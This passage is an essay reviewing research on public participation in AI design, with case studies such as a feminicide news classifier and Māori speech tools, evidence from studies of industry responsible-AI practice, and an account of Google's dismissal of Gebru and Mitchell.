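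Formal targets narrowed the work further. One interviewee explained that these "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", so anyone who wanted to prioritise participants' concerns had to "fight more with management". Business needs or a sponsor's wishes could also require a team to consult more people. In the public sector, the law sometimes determined who could take part. A researcher on social welfare systems said the children affected had no say because they could not legally make such decisions.

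The researcher who defended two-hour sessions also said that full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man. The Scandinavian unions could bargain over the decisions that mattered to their members without attending every meeting. Delgado and colleagues also reject the idea that some participation is always better than none. A token exercise can waste people's time, strengthen those who already have power, or use up the opportunity for a better one.

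Some teams replaced the affected people with substitutes. Teachers played children in a project on robots, and trained actors played patients in a project on a health chatbot. A technology company asked employees to speak for customers with similar backgrounds. In other teams, user researchers talked to the participants and passed on what they heard, so the people building the algorithm hardly met the participants.

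A newer kind of substitute is a model trained on a person's choices, which then votes on their behalf. One team tried this for a system that allocated resources, asking people to choose between pairs of options. Many at first favoured options that brought resources closer to them. After more comparisons, they started to consider poverty and income, and by the end their priorities had changed a good deal. The researcher compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". A model trained on the early answers would have kept voting according to views these people no longer held, whereas people meeting in person could have told each other that they had changed their minds.

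### A more hopeful atlas

A more recent survey seems to show participants having more influence. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects around the world. Communities lead 39 of them, the largest category, while public consultation accounts for only six. Participants took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects.

Much of the difference comes from how each study chose its cases.

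| | Delgado and colleagues | Mushkani |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 research papers | 131 projects |
| Main places searched | Computing conferences | Public documents, mostly on public, civic and humanitarian projects |
| Test for inclusion | The team used participatory techniques to design an AI system | Documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions |
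| Participation in setting the purpose or problem | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
| Participation in building the model | 8 (10%) | 9 (7%) in development, 16 (12%) in training |

Suppose a team held one workshop about the layout of an app and then built what it had already planned. Delgado and colleagues would count the project, because the team used a participatory method. Mushkani would leave it out, because the atlas excludes user testing that gives people no influence over decisions. Many of the 80 papers would probably be excluded for the same reason. The share of influential participation in the atlas is therefore high partly because Mushkani left out projects without it.

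Mushkani also started from an existing collection of 95 projects and added others, such as public registers of algorithms and community-controlled language technology, specifically to broaden the coverage of governance. This raised the number of projects with participation in governance, which is 72. The conference papers are slanted the other way, because researchers submit to these venues to report technical or design work. A tenants' group that successfully oversees a city's software has little reason to appear there.

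The categories don't match exactly either. A person may be present while a team formulates a problem but have no power to change the formulation. In borderline cases, Mushkani sometimes inferred participation from documents such as a city's algorithm register with recorded oversight. Such a register may let residents comment, which Arnstein would have called consultation. Mushkani gave 25 of the 131 records the lowest grade for evidence and marked 24 as candidates for review.

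Mushkani says that the atlas is not a census. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources, and 64 of the projects are in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Well-funded projects with a website and communications staff are easier to find than local groups that keep their records on paper. Although most of the projects began in 2021 or later, the two studies can't show whether participation has become more influential since Delgado and colleagues did their work.

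Despite their opposite biases, the studies agree that participants seldom help build the model. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues thought that people without technical training could not discuss design choices until someone explained the likely effects of each. That is probably part of the reason, and time and good teaching could fix it. If a community helps define a problem but has no say in what counts as success for the model, it may get a system that solves a slightly different problem.

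### The feminicide news classifier

Participants helped to build the model in Data Against Feminicide, a project that involves D'Ignazio's laboratory at MIT. Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many governments in the Americas keep poor records of these deaths, so activists such as María Salguero in Mexico compile counterdata, largely from news reports. They have to read many distressing articles, often several about the same death, and the project set out to reduce this burden with machine learning.

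Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, describes how researchers began by interviewing ten activist groups about how they found and recorded feminicides, then designed two tools with two of the groups. One tool highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other searches the news, estimates the probability that each article reports a feminicide, and emails the likely ones to the activists. One of the two groups supplied a search query and helped pick out relevant and irrelevant articles to train the model, and other groups contributed examples.

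The activists' most important decision was to refuse full automation. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, the activists did not think anyone could write a general definition of feminicide for a machine to apply. They also saw reading about each woman and recording her death as a way of honouring her, and did not want to hand that over. The researchers accepted this, so the software finds articles and the activists still decide which deaths to record. Few of the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied gave participants that kind of influence over a system's purpose.

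*Data Feminism* treats emotion as a source of knowledge, and the activists' refusal to automate the whole task illustrates this. A developer who knew only that the task was slow and upsetting would reasonably have tried to automate all of it. The activists knew which distress was useless, such as that of reading the tenth report of the same killing, and which was part of the work, so the system now groups articles about the same event.

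*News as Data for Activists* (Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues) reports that 26 groups were using the alerts, out of more than 150 that Dogan counted in the wider movement. For Women Count USA, which records killings across the United States, the search matched about 15,000 articles a day in its main news source, and the classifier kept roughly 140 of them, under 1%. Dawn Wilcox of that group wrote that she had found 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen. An Argentine group, Mujeres de Negro Rosario, said the tool saved time and "the emotional burden".

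However, the first version worked better for some than for others. Seven groups, four in the United States and three in Latin America, tried it for eight weeks in 2021. Each week they rated from 1 to 5 whether the tools had made their work easier or less taxing.

| What the group tracked | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in encounters with police | 2.75 |
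| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (the other four groups) | 3.86 |

Some weeks the groups that tracked Black or Indigenous women received no relevant articles, and at other times they received so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time. Dogan suggests that the training examples may have included too few articles about these women, or that the search query missed relevant articles. Newspapers also report these women's deaths less often and often leave out the victim's race, so some of the articles the groups needed did not exist. Before the trial, the model classified 81% of 74 test articles correctly, but that was too few articles to check its accuracy for each group of victims.

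The researchers then trained separate models with some of these groups. For killings by police, they combined a model that recognises police violence with one that separates feminicides from other police violence. Bhargava and colleagues found that the new models returned a much higher share of relevant articles. Dogan concludes that participation could not fully prevent this kind of failure. But it exposed the failure within weeks, because the people who knew what was missing were using the tool and the researchers kept asking them about it.

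The activists' power was limited because they did not own the system. It ran on servers belonging to researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, and depended on Media Cloud, an academic archive of online news. When Media Cloud had technical problems in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts stopped for more than three months and the activists could not fix them. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the project inside universities leaves open who should own and govern it in the long term.

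The universities thus covered at least part of the cost by providing servers and researchers' time, and the activists contributed expertise and labour. Neither Dogan nor Bhargava and colleagues name a funder, but the library record of a later brief about the project, *Data activism against feminicide*, lists the US National Science Foundation as its sponsor. The project has since grown, and its entry for a prize from Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, describes working with five human rights organisations in Brazil and starting again with a group in Kenya.

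### Te Hiku Media's speech tools

A community that owns its data has a stronger position than the activists had. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, leads the work on Māori speech recognition that Klein and D'Ignazio mention as a challenge to the status quo. The people developing the technology therefore belong to the community whose language it is meant to revive, rather than advising a university or company from outside.

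Mushkani treats Indigenous language technology as a distinct form of participation, in which a community exercises authority through the licence on its data. Mushkani cites a paper by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, about "closing the door" on open Indigenous data. Whoever controls the licence can decide who may use recordings of the language, and for what. The community has decision power in a strict sense, because a company that wants the recordings for its own product has to ask, and the community can refuse.

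The case is good evidence that an Indigenous organisation can lead the development of AI, but Klein and D'Ignazio's account is too brief to support more than this. It does not cover who pays for the work, how well the speech recognition performs, or how speakers of the language settle disagreements about it. It also does not show whether ordinary speakers have much say in the organisation, a question that also arose for the community organisations in *Design Justice*.

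### The annotation workshops

Labelling data is the clearest example of participation as work. Companies usually send the task to anonymous people on online platforms, with categories and instructions written by someone else. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried to organise it differently. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part in labelling news articles about violence against women. Several of the organisers had worked on the feminicide classifier and wondered whether software could help journalists report such violence more responsibly.

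The organisers drafted a list of good reporting practices, such as explaining the wider pattern of violence, and bad ones, such as blaming the victim. Fifty people discussed it at an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and immediately found gaps. They wanted the list to cover photographs as well as text, and to include the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. One facilitator recalled participants finding "six other things" wrong with an article that the organisers had already labelled.

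Other differences could not be resolved by adding categories. Naming the exact location of a crime is normal in some of the places participants came from, but not in others. An example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase with a long history of excusing men who kill women. The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, agreed on a working list. The English workshop's participants, who came from countries as different as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree.

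Gao and colleagues aim for a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose in a particular place. The ten design justice principles leave open how to handle disagreement, and this is a sensible answer, at least when people can work in separate groups. Gao and colleagues admit that agreement was easier to reach because the participants already shared feminist commitments. A workshop that included editors who defended sensational headlines would have been a harder test of the approach.

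Participants influenced much more than the labels. They contributed articles from their own regions, and some led discussion groups. After the workshops, 28 people kept labelling articles on their own, with a group chat and weekly meetings for support. Two of them later proposed a study of where the labels disagreed. Unlike all 80 earlier projects, this one also left open whether to build an AI tool. Some participants feared that AI would make news stories more alike or introduce errors, and one suggested that discussing the coverage might be useful enough to make the tool unnecessary. By the time Gao and colleagues published, the work had produced a labelled dataset and a network of people, but no tool.

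The organisers kept control of the budget. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered. For the later ones, participants received $60 and group leaders $100. People who continued labelling got $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled more articles. One person labelled 60, earning at most about $3 per article, which is low pay for reading about murders. The organisers considered asking participants how to divide the money, but decided against it because the university's rules and the difficulty of paying people abroad left so little to decide.

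That reasoning is understandable, but it resembles what Delgado and colleagues heard from practitioners who narrowed participation for practical reasons. The organisers could have explained the limits and asked which of two or three affordable schemes people preferred. They describe the decision openly, along with late payments that researchers sometimes had to advance themselves. Feedback on the payments was mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues note that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

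### How far do these cases generalise?

The successful cases come from a small group of connected researchers. D'Ignazio helped to write the accounts of the classifier and the workshops, and Dogan worked in the same laboratory. People who run a project know it best, but they also have reasons to judge it favourably. Nobody outside these projects has tested how much the participants could have changed. The organisers' admissions, such as the failure for Indigenous women or the unpaid first workshop, are therefore more convincing than their general claims of success. Klein and D'Ignazio contrast the classifier's popularity with the many tools that nobody uses because their makers consulted no one, but they don't systematically compare tools made with and without consultation.

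The projects are also small, and some are at an early stage. For *AI for Abolition*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) worked with people who practise restorative justice, which aims to repair harm instead of punishing offenders. They interviewed nine practitioners, six of whom joined a later session to imagine useful technology. The researchers used these conversations to draw up criteria for judging language models, such as avoiding words like "punishment" and recognising unequal power between the people in a conflict. The practitioners clearly influenced the criteria, but the researchers had not yet used them to compare models when the paper appeared, so it could not show whether this influence led to a better system.

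None of these projects took place inside a large firm, where a product has to make money and may serve millions of people. The activists could refuse automation partly because their partners had no sales target that depended on it. A university can also end a year of workshops without a product. These cases show that affected people can make good decisions about data and AI when they get the chance, which some practitioners doubt. But we can't infer from these projects how often a company would give people that chance.

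### What community organisations say about their partners

Outside such closely watched projects, partnerships meant to help communities have often disappointed them. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from charities, government bodies and international organisations about 14 "AI for social good" projects, in fields such as farming, health and aid for refugees. These organisations' partners were mostly universities and technology companies. D'Ignazio also co-wrote this study, but the projects the interviewees judged were not her own.

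Only two of the 14 projects had led to a system in use. Some were still running, so the number may have risen since. But the researchers found their interviewees through public websites and reports, and projects that appear there probably had more money or better results than most.

Funders had a great deal of influence. One organisation sent a technology company several ideas for a grant, and the company chose one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for a student team to help for three months. The students built a language model to analyse policy documents and published a paper about it, but the organisation never got to use the model. Another interviewee described building a data platform with "all the things the funder wants to see in it", and feared that nobody in the field would want it in that form.

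The partners also measured success differently. Researchers wanted accurate models they could publish, while the organisations wanted something their staff or the public could use. In one partnership, the university got its publications, but the community that was supposed to benefit did not adopt the model. Companies wanted to sell their software without changing it, while the organisations wanted to adapt it.

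The organisations contributed work as well as opinions. For a project on grassland, staff measured grass at about a thousand places to provide training data. Other organisations obtained ethical approval from governments, cleaned datasets, or persuaded mothers who feared a scam to give their phone numbers to a health service. An official in Chile noticed that a student team's model for ranking environmental complaints looked too accurate, and warned that it had probably memorised its training data. Lin and colleagues argue that technology teams often overlook this work. In Sloane and colleagues' terms, this was participation as work, although the partnerships had promised something closer to participation as justice.

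Many interviewees nonetheless praised projects that had failed to deliver. They valued what they had learned, the publicity, or the "wow effect" of showing an impressive model to their bosses. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on participants' satisfaction. People may lower their expectations to match what they got, and an organisation that needs its next grant has little to gain from complaining. The chief technology officer of one non-profit wondered whether to let a university lead a joint application, because universities usually won the money.

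The interviewees instead wanted partners to come to them before choosing a problem, let them help lead the project, and train their staff to maintain the result. One who worked with refugees said of companies looking for somewhere to try out a product, "don't contact me until I contact you." Lin and colleagues interviewed staff, but not the refugees, farmers or patients whom the organisations serve.

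The two systems that reached the public fit this advice. One is a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and the other helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. In both cases the organisation started the project, helped choose the solution and obtained training for its staff. But five of the other interviewees had also started their projects, and none of those projects had produced a system in use, so taking the lead was not enough.

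Paying the developers helped one organisation but not another. The organisation behind the misinformation platform wanted to decide for itself what to build, so it hired a technology company and chose a simple statistical model that its users could run without highly trained analysts. The organisation that measured the grass also brought in outside developers, but it lost their technical support when its funding ended after a year.

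## What stops practitioners inside companies from working this way?

Most practitioners who have talked to researchers about public participation like the idea. They lack the time, money and training to do much of it, but a bigger obstacle is that they can't share decisions that only their managers can make. By the time a team consults anyone outside the company, executives have usually decided what the product is for and when it will launch.

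### Participation in commercial AI labs

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied how AI companies involve the public. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine practitioners at companies of various sizes and three outside experts on participation. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies.

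The interviewees thought well of participation. Some saw it as a duty to society, and one thought it was good business because people can tell a company what they want from a product. But when the researchers asked which methods they had used, most described projects they had only heard about. The method they named most often was asking outsiders, generally subject experts rather than members of the public, to comment on a product's design or usability.

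One obstacle is that a team has to build relationships long before those relationships produce anything. As one practitioner put it, "you actually have to invest before you need something from people." The benefits of participatory work are also hard to quantify, so other projects take priority. One interviewee expected it to rank below making language models more truthful. Many practitioners also had no background in social science and had never worked with community groups.

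Interviewees also often couldn't say who in their company was responsible for participation, and projects tended to start when somebody ran into a particular design problem. Their companies didn't reward the work. Overstretched staff had no time to find colleagues who had already tried something similar, so a team could repeat another team's mistakes without knowing it.

Some practitioners were afraid of exploiting the people they invited, and two used the term "participation-washing". One imitated the attitude they disliked: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." This concern did not necessarily lead to better participation, and many felt they didn't have enough support to do deeper participatory work well.

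The same practitioner recalled a project in which the company was unhappy with what participants had said, and the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer". The company had paid for participation and carried it out, but participants could influence the result only if they agreed with a decision somebody else had already made.

Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since details of a method might count as intellectual property and publicity might damage their reputation. Outside criticism seemed to do them little financial harm. One interviewee said that five years of bad headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". Without published accounts, companies can't learn from each other, and outsiders can't tell how much participation takes place.

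The last obstacle is that some products have no defined use. People can give useful comments on a particular app, because they can imagine using it or having someone use it on them. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result.

The sample is small, and most participants were already interested in the subject. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, 12 people refused outright, and three of those who took part would not let the researchers quote them. The study therefore can't show how common each obstacle is. But enthusiasts should know more than their colleagues about any participatory projects in their companies, so the fact that they could describe so few suggests such projects are rare. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that some participants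 may have kept quiet about confidential work, but think it more likely that there was little to report.

### Deadlines, metrics and reorganisations

There is more research on "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems. Most of this work requires less from a company than participation does. A team can compare error rates between groups, for example, without giving any outsider a say. If practitioners struggle to get even this done, they are unlikely to get permission to share decisions with outsiders.

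*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former AI ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. Their colleagues were usually friendly but put launch dates first. Leaders set these dates to impress investors, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. One interviewee recalled the typical reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." The ethics workers usually had no authority to insist.

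Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) saw similar pressure in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed managers and then ran workshops in which teams planned tests of how well their products worked for different groups. Seven teams completed both workshops, which were two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to keep planning in between, but none had discussed their plans. These teams had volunteered, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. One product manager said the company was launching at full speed in every region and language at once.

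Metrics cause a different problem. Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as monthly users that every team tries to raise. Ali and colleagues describe an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm, but had to prove that the company would otherwise lose more money than the change would cost. He never saw evidence that strong. The company required no comparable proof for leaving the product as it was, so any uncertainty favoured making no change.

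Practitioners in an earlier study had the same difficulty. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Many had to describe their responsible AI work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost, none of which measures whether a product treats people fairly. The work often did not count in performance reviews, and 11 of the 26 volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs.

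Frequent reorganisations undo some of what practitioners achieve. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already attempted. Reorganisations also break up the working relationships ethics staff depend on. A community organisation would have the same problem, because the manager who promised it a say might be running a different team by the time the promise mattered.

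Without formal authority, practitioners rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to win support for their work one colleague at a time. One practitioner tried to find out who had the most influence on each team before presenting any results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This argument can work well when a harm also makes the product worse for customers, but it is less useful when the product works as its customers want and the harm falls on somebody else.

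Persuasion also depends on who happens to be listening, and the individuals who attempt it bear the risk. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

These studies mainly record the views of responsible AI practitioners, who may overestimate how much their companies neglect their work. Ali and colleagues therefore also spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He argued that a small team could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. His point about the team's size is reasonable, but he also said that ethical problems "rarely surface" at his company, although academics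 had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### What has changed since 2023?

The most recent review of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and finds progress. One of the earliest studies, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* by Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), combined 35 interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners. When other researchers surveyed practitioners in 2024, a larger share considered fairness important, although the two samples are not strictly comparable. Fairness testing used to be mostly a response to scandals or the hobby of a few employees, but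 it is now routine in some companies. Some practitioners' performance targets include documenting how models behave.

The low priority of the work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies put responsible AI behind other AI development. This figure measures how often researchers hear the complaint, not the proportion of companies it applies to. However, the complaint still appears in papers from 2024 and 2025, after many companies had created specialist roles. Contact with users has also increased since 2023, but it usually happens through user researchers, after the team has finished the main features.

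The clearest recent figures on who takes part come from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Each described a particular system they had worked on. While 58% had involved typical users, only 11% had involved people who were affected without using the system, though 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve it.

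Practitioners in the survey most often said that developers (44%), top executives (35%) and lawyers (35%) decide which people to involve. They named people responsible for ethics (14%) or user researchers (9%) much less often. Most respondents came from a paid online panel, and many were British men. The advertisement mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who cared about the subject. If so, practice elsewhere could be worse.

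Some practitioners do not support responsible AI work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on meetings observed during much of 2023 at a technology organisation that wanted to improve its responsible AI procedures. The researchers had planned to work on templates, checklists and audits, but found that resistance from the practitioners who were supposed to use them was the more urgent problem. The finding comes from only one organisation, but it helps to balance studies that recruit enthusiasts. If a company gave its teams more time and freedom, some would use them for other work.

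The evidence also has important gaps. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) broadens the geographic coverage a little with interviews of 26 practitioners in 23 countries. The interviews suggest that teams need agreed definitions of fairness and formal procedures for applying them. Most studies examine older, single-purpose systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace of work may create different problems.

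### One product from idea to release

A software company might want to sell large landlords a tool that reads tenants' repair requests and ranks them by urgency. The landlords are the customers, and their office staff are the users. The tenants are the affected community, and one of them could spend a week without heating because the tool misread a request.

| Step | What the two books would ask for | Who could grant it |
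|---|---|---|
| Choosing the product | Tenants' organisations help decide what the problem is, and can reject the tool | Executives, and the landlords they hope to sell to |
| Planning the work | The company pays tenants for their time and agrees in writing who decides and who owns the result | Product manager for the pay; executives and lawyers for the agreement |
| Collecting data | The team finds out how the repair records came about and whose requests are missing | Data scientists, lawyers, and the landlords who hold the records |
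| Defining success | Tenants help decide what counts as urgent, and the team compares results for intersecting groups | Product manager, and the landlords |
| Testing | Tenants try the tool while the team can still make large changes | Product manager |
| Release | Tenants can delay or stop the launch | Executives |

The first step, deciding what a system is for, is probably the hardest to open to the people it affects. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all had been given the purpose by their own management or a customer's, and only three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing. Tenants might say that their landlord employs too few plumbers and that ranking repair requests won't help. The company selling the ranking software has little reason to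 ask them, because it earns nothing if the landlord hires plumbers instead.

At the planning stage, a sympathetic product manager could probably find the money to pay some tenants, but choosing them is less straightforward. According to a 2024 study summarised in *Participatory AI* (2025), companies tend to think of the public as groups they can calculate, while the participatory tradition lets people identify themselves as a public. The company might therefore recruit twenty tenants of suitable ages and incomes and overlook the tenants' association, which could bargain with the company. Executives and lawyers would have to approve a written agreement with the association, and they would be reluctant to give away ownership of a product before it exists.

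Getting suitable data would be difficult because the landlords hold the repair records, which may not show a tenant's race, disability or first language. Several teams in Madaio and colleagues' study had considered filling such gaps by asking their own employees for personal data. One participant pointed out that this data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us". A tool tested on messages from software engineers might work badly for a tenant who writes in a second language.

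The measure of success matters even more, because it determines what the developers train the model to do. A landlord might want to spend less on emergency call-outs, while tenants might care most about how long anyone waits without heat. Madaio and colleagues describe a similar conflict over a tool for detecting fraud in money transfers. One side wanted the strictest possible model, and the business side did not want it to flag almost every client. The disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight" before the team brought the two sides together to talk. The people whose transfers the tool might wrongly flag were not included. The team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its technical manager explained that the customer decides which metric is best.

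The company would probably involve tenants at the testing stage, if at all. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, the most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and testing how easy a system is to use (41%). Tenants could still improve the wording of the request form, but changing the definition of urgency would mean retraining the model and missing the launch date. Managers may also hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders.

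Suppose the tests go ahead and show that the tool regularly underrates requests from elderly tenants. Seven of the ten interviewees said such findings could clash with managers' or colleagues' personal beliefs about the product. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said managers would act when "it's bad press". The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", which is almost exactly what the practitioner in Groves and colleagues' study had experienced. Two accounts can't show that such pressure is common, but they do come from separate studies.

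By the release date, the people who know about the problem may be unable to stop the launch. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that being loud about slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do". More companies now record the failures that users report after release, which could help. But the users of this tool are the landlord's office staff, and a tenant whose request is at the bottom of the list may not know that software put it there.

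### Shortage of resources or refusal to share authority?

The company could remove some of these obstacles with money and training, without executives giving up control of any decision. It could pay tenants, hire staff who have worked with community groups, translate the form, collect test messages from tenants who agree to share personal details, and allow another two months before launch.

Other obstacles come from how the company is run, and managers could remove these without sharing power with anyone. They could make someone responsible for participation, count it in performance reviews and keep teams together for longer. One ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study had once been advised that getting the chief executive to make fairness a North Star metric "would have just changed everything". That might well have helped the ethics staff, but tenants still have no say in what counts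 as fair if the chief executive chooses the metric.

Only a transfer of authority would let tenants change the tool's purpose, set its measure of success, own part of it or stop its release. Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop for people interested in responsible AI, where several discussion groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members and investors, to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. Even this sympathetic audience's proposal did not include a veto for affected communities.

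Outsiders can't always tell a shortage of resources from a refusal, because managers also decide how much time and money a team gets. "We don't have time" can mean that somebody chose an early launch date and won't move it. Cases where a team has resources are therefore more informative. The practitioner whose company wanted a different answer was satisfied with the funding and support for participation, but the money came with pressure to produce the answer the company wanted. This is one person's account, but a lack of resources doesn't easily explain it.

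Managers can defend keeping the final decision because they are responsible for the company's contracts and its staff's wages, while a tenants' association could block a launch without bearing any of the cost. This is a fair objection to giving tenants a general veto, but a weaker one to sharing a single decision with them. The company could let tenants set one binding rule, for example that a request about a broken boiler in winter always goes to the top of the list. This would fall well short of community control, but it would give tenants power over something that matters to them.

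*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), another interview study, is more pessimistic. It describes an "ethical glass ceiling" that allows practitioners small improvements but no fundamental change, and concludes that participatory ideals are currently "structurally unachievable". Interviews can show that practitioners keep hitting this limit, but not that it can't be changed. Scandinavian unions got employers to share decisions about technology by bargaining collectively. A practitioner who has to persuade one product manager at a time has much less bargaining power.

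## How do profit, secrecy and politics limit what companies accept?

Practitioners who want to share decisions with outsiders need approval from managers who answer to investors. Some critics of the industry argue that these managers will let outsiders help improve a product but won't give them the power to stop it. Since 2025 the US government has also pushed companies away from much of what the two books recommend.

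### The argument from profit

Suppose the company expects the tool that ranks tenants' repair requests to earn $2 million. Testing it with tenants costs $20,000 and should bring in an extra $50,000 from landlords, so the company gains $30,000. If tenants can also veto the release, and there is a 10% chance that they will, the company's expected loss from the veto is $200,000 (10% of $2 million), much more than it gains from the testing. This calculation leaves out the harm to tenants because the company doesn't pay for it.

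The result changes if harm is expensive for the company. Suppose the tenants would veto only a dangerous tool, and releasing one would cost $3 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. Each veto would then save the company $1 million, an expected saving of $100,000. But managers who believed the tenants' warning could cancel the release themselves and save the same money, so they would still have a reason to prefer advice to a veto.

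Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Klein and D'Ignazio apply the term to AI companies, citing environmental damage, worse jobs, surveillance of workers and discrimination. They argue that the interests of shareholders and the public rarely align, and that companies leave these problems alone because solving them would not raise profits.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google engineer who now leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that a few companies control the resources needed to build AI. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) attributes the previous decade's advances mainly to these companies' data and computing power, rather than to scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who need these resources depend on the companies they might want to criticise. Whittaker thinks this puts critics inside and outside universities in a "treacherous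 position" and deprives the public of knowledge about what AI costs.

The argument also applies to governments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 27 patterns by which the industry influences the rules meant to restrain it. The researchers took these patterns from other studies and news reports, so the list shows the range of tactics but not how often they succeed.

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its own product. Both companies gave up some revenue, though probably little compared with their total sales. These decisions fit the claim that companies make ethical concessions more readily when they lose little revenue by doing so. The AI Now Institute quotes Whittaker, its former head, as saying, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue", but that is too strong, given what IBM and Amazon did.

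### The business case for participation

Supporters of participation inside companies often reply that it is profitable, because affected people can point out flaws while they are still cheap to fix, identify customers the company has missed, and make others more willing to use the product. Early consultation might prevent failures like that of the tax-credit tool, which almost nobody used in Spanish or Vietnamese. Even Klein and D'Ignazio, who criticise the profit motive, credit consultation for the feminicide classifier's popularity.

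This case is plausible, but the evidence is mostly individual examples. A fair test would compare similar products made with and without participation, including those that failed. The case is also strongest when the affected people are customers, which the tenants are not.

The business case therefore conflicts with the argument from profit over shared control, but not over consultation. The best business reason to share control is to gain trust, because people who have seen companies ignore advice may refuse to help until they get a binding say. A company that needs their data or goodwill might then have to give them one. Te Hiku Media can insist on terms because it controls recordings that companies want, but tenants whose landlord already holds their records have much less to bargain with.

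### Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other researchers on a paper about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the models' energy use and the prejudices in the web text used to train them. Google was developing such models and already used one in its search engine.

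In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their supporters, urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because, she said, they changed nothing.

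On 2 December, Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and told her that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias, and had arrived a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Her team replied that the company often approved papers at short notice. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, and promised a review.

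Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality at Google. On the day it dismissed her, Google told staff it would change its procedures for publishing research and would consider progress on diversity when it assessed senior managers.

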